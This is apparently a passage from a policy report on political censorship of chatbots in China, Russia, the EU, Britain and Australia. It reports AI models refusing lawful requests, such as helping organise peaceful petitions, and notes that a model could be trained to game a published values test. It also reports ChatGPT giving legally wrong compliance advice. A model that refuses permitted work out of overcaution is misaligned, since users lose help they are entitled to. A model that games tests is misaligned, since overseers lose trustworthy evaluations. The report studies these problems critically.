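The judge can also affect the result. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. Liu and colleagues also used AI reviewers, but people checked a sample of 480 responses and found nearly the same gap between China and foreign countries in English, 77.3% against 21.6%. This makes the refusal figures fairly reliable, but the boundary between deflection and partial help is less certain.

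Other studies also found restrictions that a count of refusals would miss. Frank followed one family of models over three generations and found that refusals fell from 25% to zero while the answers moved closer to the Communist Party's account.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence on omissions is thin for China, however, because in the English test for crimes, the models' descriptions agreed on an accusation against only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures.

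Developers may prefer deflection because it attracts less attention. A polite answer about official procedures gives users less to complain about than a blunt refusal, which they can screenshot and post. In the model of refusal above, this means that withholding help does less harm to the developer.

### American models show a weaker version

The American models refused no requests about foreign countries, but they refused 22.9% of requests about China. Nearly all of these refusals involved organising. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply that the models refused about 44% of requests for help with organising peacefully in China, while answering almost every request to write an essay.

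Fear of the CAC probably doesn't explain this. The companies may have trained their models to be careful when users could face arrest, since organising a protest is more dangerous in Wuhan than in Lisbon. The models may also have learned from news reports to connect Chinese protests with danger. A refusal can protect someone who doesn't understand the risk, but it also denies help to an activist who does.

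Frank's results suggest that American models are cautious specifically about organising. He gave 46 models questions about politically sensitive events in China, such as the Tiananmen killings, and matching questions about Western events, such as the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. None of the leading Western models treated the two kinds of question differently. Such a model may describe the 1989 Tiananmen protests in detail but decline to help plan a peaceful protest.

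Companies can also become cautious about domestic politics without a government order. Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others, and that two Russian models refused most often when asked about Russians. But Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Bad publicity can also hurt a company, and it is greatest where the company has the most customers. Extra caution about domestic politics therefore doesn't prove government pressure.

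### Weighing the explanations

Liu and colleagues leave three explanations open: caution about penalties, spillover from safety training, and the contents of the training data.

**Fear of penalties** fits the main results best. It explains why models treat the same petition as a problem when the city is Chinese, and why they refuse to help with criticism as well as organising. There is also direct evidence that regulators pay attention to political answers. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's own account of its 2025 campaign, in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

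The large differences between companies are harder to explain, because they all face the same national rules. Companies may judge the risk differently, or provincial officials may make different demands. The refusal model can fit either explanation by changing p or F, which also makes it hard to disprove.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is caution. If officials privately test whether a chatbot helps with petitions, a developer whose chatbot refuses to help with them is doing what the officials require, even if it appears to refuse more than the rule requires.

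**Spillover from safety training** occurs when a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. This clearly happens to some extent. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine? (2025)* reports that DeepSeek R1 refuses political content with negligible malicious intent, and so does Llama 3.1, whose developer, Meta, does not have to follow Chinese rules. Spillover could explain why Doubao refuses so many requests about foreign countries. But it can't easily explain the difference between the Calgary and Dalian petitions, since neither is dangerous.

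Frank's work is further evidence against a general spillover. He examined how models internally represent political and safety subjects, and found the two almost entirely separate in models from three developers but closely linked in a fourth developer's model. If political refusals were only a side effect of safety training, we would expect the two subjects to be linked more often.

Developers can also create spillover by training a model on political and safety refusals together. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments can use alignment techniques for censorship, cites a set of refusal targets, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. If a developer puts protests and bomb-making in the same set of refusal examples, the model may learn to treat them as similar, and the regulation would then have caused the spillover.

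**Training data** probably contributes as well. Chinese censors have removed many accounts of protests from the text that developers collect, and some of the remaining text comes from state media. A model trained on this text may have less information about a protest or may have learned to recommend official channels. The higher refusal rates in Chinese fit this explanation.

But missing knowledge can't explain most of what Liu and colleagues found. A model that can plan a petition in Ottawa has the general skills to plan one in Xiamen. Frank also found that the models he studied generally had the knowledge they withheld. When he suppressed the internal signal for political sensitivity in four models, three gave accurate answers and the fourth mostly invented events.

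Training data and penalties also overlap as explanations. When BaiChuan changed its data sources under the CAC's supervision, the regulator affected the model through its data. A study that treats them as alternatives could attribute the result to data alone and overlook the official pressure behind it.

On current evidence, fear of penalties or direct official demands probably explain most of the difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries. Spillover better explains refusals of requests about foreign and invented places. Training data may affect the wording of answers more than the decision to refuse, though no study has measured this directly.

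### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could test the role of training data by comparing an open-weight model before and after fine-tuning. They could give the early version the opening lines of two matching petitions, one about Calgary and one about Dalian. If the early version continues both equally well but the fine-tuned version refuses only the Dalian petition, the developer introduced the difference during fine-tuning. If the early version already does worse on the Dalian petition, the training data are a more likely cause.

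To test for spillover, researchers could instead train a copy of a model to refuse only non-political dangerous requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. If the copy starts refusing petitions about China but not about Canada, safety training can create the gap without any political examples. If it treats both petitions the same, spillover is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Changes in enforcement would help test whether fear of penalties drives the extra refusals. Researchers could run the same requests every month and look for a jump in refusals after a CAC campaign or after a province raises its pass mark. They could also compare a company's public chatbot with a version it doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, because the Interim Measures do not cover the second one. A large difference between two versions built from the same data would point to regulation,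 though less clearly if the company also adapted each version to its customers' tastes.

If a regulator started penalising needless refusals, developers who refuse out of caution would probably answer lawful petitions more often. A model that refuses because of accidental spillover would change only if its developer found and corrected the fault.

None of these tests can show whether a company followed its instructions or went beyond them. To find out, researchers would need the officials' test questions, the company's refusal examples and the messages between the officials and the company. The refusal in Dalian was collateral censorship if the officials asked only about violent unrest and the company added peaceful petitions itself, but if petitions were already on the officials' list, the company was following an order.

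## Values tests tied to state support in Russia

Russia's first AI law offers state support, and possibly exclusive use in some sectors, to developers whose models comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". It requires no approval before launch, whereas China requires developers to complete filing before they release a chatbot.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, held the bill's first reading on 7 July 2026 and its last on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). President Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. The law has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government.

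### Sovereign and national models

The law covers large foundation models, meaning programs with at least one billion parameters that can do many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, Sberbank's GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. The threshold is low, since businesses now use models with three billion parameters or more (Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law doesn't cover narrow tools, such as a website's recommendation system.

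The main duties apply only to developers of models with one of two special statuses, "sovereign" or "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions:

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A Russian company under the majority control of the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship | Same |
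| Development | The company controls every stage and can repeat the whole process, including training | The company controls the essential characteristics but may use open-source components |
| Location | Russian-owned data centres in Russia process requests and store data | Same |
| Content | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and traditional values | Same |

An industry source told the news outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's met those for national status, Meduza reports. According to Denuo, a company could base a national model on an open Chinese one such as Qwen or DeepSeek. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, expects the register to include at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027, according to Profile (2026).

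The benefits could be large. SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026) lists advantages in public procurement, access to data from state information systems and early adoption in some sectors. The law also lets companies train sovereign and national models on lawfully obtained or openly available copyrighted works without the owners' consent. Developers of other models do not get this exemption, so a company that avoids the values check may face higher upfront costs.

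### What a model has to comply with

According to SecurityLab, officials will rely on Presidential Decree No. 809 of November 2022 and do not plan to write a separate list of values for AI. The decree names 17 values, including patriotism, a strong family and the unity of Russia's peoples. SecurityLab says the main unsolved problem is how to turn ideas such as justice and historical memory into technical criteria.

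Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the Second World War began, and it accurately explains that Germany and the Soviet Union had secretly agreed to divide Poland. An examiner could still decide that the answer offends historical memory or shows a lack of patriotism, and the developer would have no definition to cite in its defence.

The requirement to comply with Russian law may restrict political answers even more. It is not limited to laws about AI or personal data, so examiners could also apply the ban on false information about the armed forces. A chatbot that repeats United Nations reports on civilian deaths in Ukraine may contradict the Defence Ministry, and an examiner could then fail the chatbot under that ban without mentioning values.

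### From application to register

The law leaves the checking procedure to the government. A draft published in November 2026 would have developers go through these steps, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), Kommersant's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) and the trade site Sostav (2026):

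1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. It also confirms that its servers are in Russia and gives the institute unlimited access to the model.
2. The institute puts test tasks to the model and assesses the answers against reference data, partly with the help of other AI models.
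3. The developer applies to the Ministry of Digital Development, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for their approval.
4. A government commission on digital development makes the final decision.
5. The ministry enters the model in a public register, and the developer gets priority in state support.

The reference data will probably matter more than the decree. If the reference answer on the war in Ukraine repeats the official account, a model has to repeat it or at least avoid contradicting it. If the final rules have no equivalent of China's 5% limit on needless refusals, the safest way to pass may be to train a model to decline all political questions.

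The draft is more open than the Chinese procedure in that the institute would publish its test tasks, so outsiders could see whether they concern bomb-making or criticism of the president. But TV Rain reports that the institute would update and publish the tasks no more than once a year, and does not mention publication of the reference data. Publishing the tasks would also make the test easier to game, because a developer could train its model to give the expected answers and change little else about its behaviour. That would weaken the test as a safety check but might leave users more freedom.

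A good score does not guarantee the status, because the security agencies or the commission can still refuse it later. Publishing the tasks will not explain a refusal by either.

The ministry had discussed a less centralised plan in the summer. In August, SecurityLab reported that developers would first assess their own models and then go to one of several accredited laboratories, which would also try to trick the models into breaking their restrictions. According to CNews (2026), officials and companies had agreed on independent laboratories instead of one appointed organisation. The November draft names a single institute, paid from the federal budget, though Sostav's report still calls it an independent laboratory. State funding spares small developers the cost of the check, but with only one examiner they cannot get a second opinion.

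### The decrees and the dates

The government was still drafting the main decrees in the autumn. On 9 October Tatyana Matveeva, an official in the president's administration, said work on the rules about cultural and spiritual values was continuing, according to Samusenko (2026) in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The ministry published a package for public consultation on 27 November. It covers access to state data and the procedure for granting the statuses, and it requires developers of national models to be able to retrain them freely. The news agency Prime (2026) quotes the ministry's claim that the rules will make AI services safer for citizens and businesses.

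News reports on the package don't mention a list of sectors where only sovereign or national models may operate. That list could affect speech more than any other decree, because it will determine who can choose which model to use.

The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on labelling, training on copyrighted works and the two statuses follow on 1 March 2027, along with the government's power to reserve sectors. The ministry wants its main decrees to apply from the same day. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) describes a long transition for models already in use. If the government reserved healthcare, for example, a hospital already using a foreign model on 1 March 2027 could keep it until 1 September 2032, as long as it processed and stored the data in Russia. The transition would not cover a hospital that adopted the same model a month later.

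### What changed after the March draft

The first draft was much broader. The ministry opened a consultation on it on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026). The draft would have let the authorities restrict or ban foreign tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, as CADE's *Russia proposes powers to restrict or ban foreign AI tools* reports. It also had a third category, "trusted" models, for government bodies and critical infrastructure. These would have had to pass an inspection involving the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026).

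| Subject | March draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole AI market | Models with at least one billion parameters |
| Foreign models | Powers to restrict or ban them | No ban, but the government may reserve some uses for Russian models |
| "Trusted" models | A special register and security inspection | Removed |
| Labelling | Mandatory for all AI-generated content | Optional for users; large platforms must provide the function |
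| Liability | Divided among developer, operator, service owner and user | Stated in general terms, with no specific penalties yet |
| Traditional values | A guiding principle | Still a guiding principle, and a condition of both statuses |

Companies, business associations and a presidential council on civil law criticised the first version. According to Denuo, the council found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. By June the government had cut the bill to 13 pages, and www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* reported that labelling was no longer mandatory and that later rules would cover liability. Meduza notes that the values provision had also drawn questions but stayed in the bill.

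The changes therefore removed some protections against deepfakes and kept the provision easiest to use against dissent. But they also removed the power to ban foreign chatbots, which could have restricted political speech far more than a values check for a few Russian models. The security agencies lost less power than the end of the "trusted" category suggests, because under the November draft they would have to approve each new status.

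### How officials enforce the same values in films

Federal Law No. 324-FZ, in force since 1 March 2026, already applies traditional values to films, series and online video in Russia. It prohibits distributing audiovisual works that "discredit" those values or promote their rejection. This law does not define the values either and relies on the same decree (Bondarev, 2026, *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content*). A research centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics had warned that the lack of specific interpretations could lead to arbitrary decisions.

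The Ministry of Culture can refuse or revoke the certificate that a film needs for distribution. On 4 March, three days after the law took effect, it refused one to *Nuremberg*, an American film about the trial of Nazi leaders. It cited non-compliance with its new order on certificates. A distributor can learn little from that reason about which of the 17 values the film violated.

For works already online, anyone can send the ministry a complaint with a link. An expert council then has 20 working days to review the work. If it finds a violation, the ministry informs Roskomnadzor, the media regulator, and the platform has 24 hours to remove the work. In March 2026 the ministry still had not named the council's members.

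The ministry could already stop films before this law. In September 2023 it revoked the certificate of *Ayta*, a thriller from Yakutia in Siberia, on the grounds that it contained information contradicting the unity of Russia's peoples. A month later it refused a certificate to Alexander Sokurov's *Fairy Tale*. The new law gave such decisions a clearer legal basis and extended the values test to online works. AI developers can also get some idea from the *Ayta* case of how officials may interpret "unity", which is on the decree's list.

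Platforms began cutting works before the law took effect. Bondarev records that the channel TNT cropped scenes of drug use from *Anora*, and that two streaming services removed nudity and a reference to suicide from Nikita Mikhalkov's *Burnt by the Sun*. Amediateka, another service, deleted Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky from scenes in a Russian series. The first two examples concern morals, but the third is political. All these cuts look like collateral censorship, though the platforms may also have had other laws in mind. Gazprom-Media, a large media company, has spent several hundred million roubles on an AI system that flags risky content.

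The film law is stricter than the AI law because it covers every distributor, while the AI law's values check covers only developers who apply for a status.

### What Russian chatbots already withhold

There is little evidence on Russian chatbots, and it predates the AI law. Noels and colleagues studied 14 models, including a preview version of GigaChat. Across all 14, censorship was mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience.

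The study also separated refusals by type. An error message, or the same preset reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal in varied wording is more likely to come from fine-tuning. Refusals of all types were rare, at 3.3% of some 156,000 responses across models and languages.

The AI law came too late to influence these results. Sberbank and Yandex already had reasons to be careful, including laws on online speech, and SecurityLab reports that the largest Russian developers already block banned requests and check their models' answers. The ministry hopes to build on their experience. For these companies, the values check may mostly certify restrictions they already have. It would matter more for a new developer that would otherwise release a less restricted model.

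The study covered only descriptions of people, so it can't show whether GigaChat would help a user write a complaint about a governor or organise a lawful petition. Researchers could test this by making matched requests about Kazan and Ankara before 1 March 2027 and again once the first models are on the register. They could compare the results with those from Russian models that had not applied for a status.

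### The case for reading it as industrial policy

Several law firms say the law mainly supports Russian developers. Denuo says it acts primarily as an incentive. Thotahewage and Tarasenko stress that it does not prohibit other models, including foreign ones. Companies can decline the check and still sell their chatbots. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the explanatory note lists faster development, technological independence, safety and more efficient government as the law's aims.

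Most of the conditions fit those aims. A ministry that depends on an American or Chinese company could suddenly lose its AI system, and Russian ownership and data centres reduce that risk, but the values condition does not. It also isn't needed to protect sensitive systems from hackers, because the FSB and FSTEC, the agency for technical information security, will separately check models used in state information systems, according to SecurityLab. The government could drop the values condition and keep the rest of its industrial policy.

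Putin has given another reason for the check. According to TV Rain, he said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly passes them on to other people, so Russia must control how its own models behave. He has a point about influence, since models do reflect their developers' choices. A country may reasonably want its schools to use a chatbot that knows its literature and history. But examiners could test that knowledge without asking whether the answers are patriotic.

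The law is mostly industrial policy, with a political condition attached to the benefits. Because the condition is openly political, officials could use it as written to reward a model for avoiding criticism of the state. They could also repurpose the power to reserve sectors, which the explanatory note justifies by the need for safety in "sensitive" areas such as state information systems. Reserving a tax database, for example, would affect few political conversations, however.

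Officials are already considering wider uses for approved models. A May version of the bill would have let the government require Russian models in banking, with the central bank's agreement, according to www1.ru (2026). Shadayev wants the approved models to have priority in education and healthcare as well as in public administration and critical infrastructure. Schools could still choose another model under a priority rule. But if the government added education to the reserved list, which it could do by decree, a history teacher would have to use a chatbot that had passed the values check.

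## Duties to reduce misinformation in the EU, Britain and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for broad social harms, including harm to elections, and to reduce them. This kind of obligation is called a systemic-risk duty. The Act lists neither values nor banned political statements, whereas Russia's AI law at least refers to an official list of values. Britain has a narrower law that punishes certain deliberate lies. Australia's government proposed a misinformation law in 2024 but withdrew it.

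### How the systemic-risk duty works

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, "civic discourse", public security, public health, minors and well-being, among other things. The act then sets up a yearly cycle:

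1. The provider assesses how its design, algorithms and moderation contribute to these risks. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Article 35 suggests options, such as changing the service's design, terms or moderation, but doesn't prescribe a particular one.
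3. An independent auditor checks the provider's compliance at the provider's expense. After any opinion other than "positive", the provider has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.
4. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the process and can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Suppose that a month before an election, users ask a large chatbot to write posts claiming that officials are miscounting postal votes. Some users are spreading a hoax, but others are volunteers who saw a real error. The provider could make the chatbot link to the counting rules and observers' reports, or it could train the model to refuse every request that alleges a miscount. The act doesn't specify which measure to use, and it is much easier for a provider to show an auditor how often the model refuses than to show that the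 public is better informed.

Article 36 allows faster action in a crisis, which the act defines as extraordinary circumstances leading to a serious threat to public security or public health. According to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*, legislators added the article late in the negotiations, in March 2022, in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If a board of national regulators recommends action, the Commission can order a provider to assess its part in the threat and act against it. The order can last three months and be extended by up to three more. The provider chooses the measures, and the Commission must publish its decision.

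### Which chatbots the act covers

In December 2026, the duty covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a service that the Commission has designated as very large:

| Service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok's answers on X | X is covered, but has not treated Grok as a risk in its reports |
| AI answers in Google Search | Covered as part of a designated search engine |
| ChatGPT when it searches the web | Designated, with duties from January 2027 |
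| ChatGPT when it does not search | Unsettled |
| A separate chatbot with no search function, or with too few users | Not covered |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ordinary chat may still count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If it does, OpenAI will have to consider election risks even when a user asks for help with a campaign leaflet.

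X's reports show how much a risk assessment depends on what the provider chooses to include. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that, before elections, designated services that offer generative AI base election information on reliable sources where possible, warn users about errors and measure the accuracy of answers. The services should also filter prompts that break their own election rules and prevent the creation of false content with a strong potential to influence behaviour. These are recommendations, but a provider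 that ignores them would have to show that it had reduced the risk in some other way.

The guidelines also advise services to reduce the reach of AI-generated misinformation about the electoral process, and give "election irregularities" as an example. False reports of irregularities can keep people from voting, but in the first hours after a vote they may be hard to tell from true reports, which are among the most important things a voter can learn.

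### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, adds little direct control over what these systems say about politics. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that used someone's medical history to frighten them away from a polling station, but it would not cover one that wrote a one-sided speech for a party.

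Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images and sound. Organisations must disclose deepfakes they publish, with lighter requirements for obvious satire. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply in August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market got longer to add the marks.

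A label leaves AI-generated content available, so it restricts speech much less than a refusal does. But a hostile government could order platforms to hide every labelled post about politics. Activists who draft leaflets with a chatbot would then lose their audience, even if the leaflets were accurate.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a section on the most powerful models. Companies that follow this section must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and "harmful manipulation". The last covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, on a large scale or among important decision-makers, rather than the accuracy of each answer. A cautious company could still decide that any persuasive political writing is a step towards manipulation. In November 2025, experts began drafting a separate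 voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

### What ChatGPT advised a platform to remove

Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, argues in *Regulating platform risk and design* that lawmakers often use words such as "design" and "risk mitigation" when they want platforms to suppress lawful speech. To see how a platform might read such laws, Keller put compliance questions to ChatGPT, including a customised version presented as an expert on trust and safety regulation.

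Keller asked what the Digital Services Act requires platforms to do about "detrimental effects on civic discourse and public security". The phrase comes from a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the act, sent to X about its August 2024 interview with Donald Trump.

ChatGPT recommended acting against "harmful content" as well as illegal content. In debates on the act, "harmful" usually included lawful speech that was offensive or misleading. ChatGPT also advised the platform to remove disinformation, much of which is legal in the EU, and to monitor posts proactively. EU law forbids requiring platforms to monitor everything their users write. ChatGPT withdrew the advice on monitoring only after Graham Smith, an expert on free expression law, cited rulings of the EU's highest court.

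ChatGPT got the law wrong and didn't mention that these duties apply only to very large services, so the test can't show what the act requires. The test also doesn't show what any platform has removed. Some people dismissed the answers as hallucinations or suggested that the model had mixed up final laws and earlier drafts.

Keller replies that the answers are alarming because they are plausible. A compliance team could reach the same conclusions from careless summaries and politicians' exaggerated claims. As with other collateral censorship, the stricter reading is safer for the company.

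So far, the leading chatbots have become less restrictive. *That Violates My Policies*, the Future of Free Speech comparison by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, found that outright refusals had become rare and that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI engaged with a wider range of views than a year earlier. Most models were still more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts on a user's behalf. ChatGPT was not yet under the systemic-risk duty, so these results can serve as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the prompts during 2027 to see whether ChatGPT becomes more cautious than chatbots outside the duty.

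### The safeguards and the Commission's position

The act requires providers to assess systemic risks, including harm to freedom of expression. A chatbot that refused all criticism of a government would therefore create a systemic risk itself, at least on paper. Article 35 also requires providers to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. The European Commission adds in its election guidelines that services should show that moderation doesn't affect the equality of candidates. The EU's courts can annul a fine, and independent researchers can request data on how a service handles these risks.

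The Commission's explanatory note on the original proposal, which Keller quotes, recorded general agreement that harmful but lawful content "should not be subject to removal obligations". The act's structure supports that position, since parliaments decide which speech is illegal and no article lets the Commission add to the list. On this reading, the Commission can demand measures that apply regardless of viewpoint, such as limits on fake accounts or better tools for users, but it can't order a company to suppress a lawful claim for being false.

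But the assessment covers more than the Commission has the power to remedy. Under the act's recitals, which explain its aims, providers should also consider information that is misleading but lawful. A company can respond by banning such information in its own terms of service, without an order from the Commission.

Breton's letter shows how this could happen through informal pressure. Breton reminded X of its legal duties just before an interview with a presidential candidate, though he did not order the company to remove anything. Civil society groups protested and others in the Commission publicly criticised the letter, so the political safeguards worked to some extent. The legal safeguards were of little use, because a letter isn't a decision that a company can easily challenge in court. Keller had maintained that the act regulated only systems, not speech, but writes that Breton's conduct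 deeply shook this belief.

### What enforcement has shown

The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned transparency. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was hard to use, and that it had restricted researchers' access to public data. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

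Other cases do concern how companies assess and reduce risks, but the harms are fairly concrete. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in a case about illegal products and later accepted its plan to fix the problem, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). It also fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive features such as infinite scroll, and TikTok disputes the finding, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

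*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. As remedies, the European Commission suggested verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and training reviewers. None of these remedies requires officials to decide whether a disputed political claim is true.

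Cases about elections would test the act's safeguards more directly. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over risks to elections, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential vote. The Commission's wider investigation of X, which covers information manipulation, was still open when it fined X in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations*.

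People who wanted the act to protect elections have been disappointed. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes a "sobering picture" from votes in Romania, Germany and Poland. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in the platforms' November 2025 reports on civic discourse and elections. Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, and Vergnolle asks how the Commission will handle contested speech if it can't enforce the act over images like these. The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026.

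There is little sign that the Commission has used the duty to censor politics, and more evidence that enforcement is slow. Slow enforcement leaves companies unsure how the Commission would treat a chatbot that helped with a disputed claim. The Commission is also preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The protocol's definition of an incident will matter, because officials will have to act before the facts are clear.

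Only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duty against the largest services, so a hostile government inside the EU couldn't do so itself. But it could change what counts as illegal content, because the act's definition relies partly on national law. In 2020, for example, Hungary introduced a penalty of up to five years in prison for spreading false or distorted claims that hinder the response to an emergency. National bans count under the act only if they comply with EU law, but it can take years to settle whether they do.

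A government outside the EU could copy Articles 34 to 36 of the Digital Services Act and give the Commission's powers to a ministry. The ministry could declare a wave of protests a threat to public security, find that a chatbot had harmed civic discourse by helping with leaflets, and fine the developer for doing too little about it. The ministry would never have to specify which statements were banned, so the developer would have to work out for itself what the chatbot should refuse.

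### Britain's false-communications offence and Ofcom

Under Section 179 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, a person commits an offence if they send a message they know to be false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. Recognised news publishers are exempt, as are licensed broadcasters in their licensed work.

A criminal court decides what is false, and the prosecution must prove what the sender knew and intended. Someone who honestly repeats a mistaken claim about a minister is therefore protected. But Russia's Article 207.3 has the same requirement, and it did not help Igor Korotkov. The requirement protects people only if judges insist on evidence that the sender knew the claim was false.

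The riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 led to early cases. Dimitrie Stoica received a three-month prison sentence for pretending in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him through Derby. Police also arrested a woman over a post that gave a false name for the Southport attacker, but took no further action. They had a serious reason to investigate, because the false name had helped inflame the riots. Even without a charge, however, an arrest can deter others from discussing a breaking story.

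The act also requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content once they know about it. An early version of the bill would have made the largest platforms address material that was legal but harmful to adults. The government dropped that requirement in 2022, after critics objected that it would lead to the removal of lawful speech. Services don't have to search for false communications in advance, because the offence isn't on the act's list of priority offences. The list does include foreign interference, which can involve disinformation spread for another state.

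When a user reports a post as a false communication under Britain's Online Safety Act, a moderator must judge what its author knew and intended, usually from the post alone, whereas a court would hear witnesses. The act requires services to have particular regard to freedom of expression, but it also allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, which gives them a strong incentive to remove doubtful posts.

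The false-communications offence in Britain's Online Safety Act depends on a person's knowledge and intent, so a chatbot can't commit it, although a user who asks one for a hoax and posts it can. Ofcom, the regulator, relies instead on the act's duties on services. It explained in November 2024 that the act covers chatbots that search several websites, services where users share AI-generated content with each other, and tools that generate pornography.

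Grok falls under Britain's Online Safety Act because it is part of X. Just Security notes that Ofcom treated Grok as a system subject to design duties, and that the act doesn't prohibit particular model outputs. In January 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok. The next month it said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app because the act doesn't cover every chatbot. The government then promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Ofcom had fined the operator of a "nudify" site £50,000 in November 2025 for lacking age checks. All of these actions concern sexual material rather than political claims.

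A hostile British government could restrict more speech without amending Section 179. Ministers can add to the list of priority offences with Parliament's approval, and in exceptional cases they can direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice for reasons such as national security or public safety. If they made false communications a priority offence, services would have to look for them proactively. A chatbot might then refuse to help a witness describe police violence because its developer couldn't tell whether the witness was lying.

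### Australia's misinformation bill

In September 2024, Australia's Labor government introduced a bill that would have defined misinformation as content that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. Unlike Britain's offence, this definition did not depend on what the speaker knew or intended. The bill covered intentional deception and coordinated fake accounts separately, as disinformation.

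The bill's list of serious harms included harm to elections, public health, groups such as religious or ethnic minorities, and the economy, including public confidence in banks. The consequences also had to be significant and far-reaching for the community, or severe for an individual. A false claim that a major bank was about to collapse could have met that standard, but a false rumour about one politician's holiday would not have.

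Australia's 2024 misinformation bill exempted parody, satire, professional news and reasonable communication for academic, artistic, scientific or religious purposes. A 2023 draft had also exempted content authorised by the government, which would have let officials make misleading claims that their critics couldn't safely make. The 2024 bill dropped that exemption after heavy criticism but kept the one for news, so a newspaper could have published a claim that counted as misinformation when a reader made it independently.

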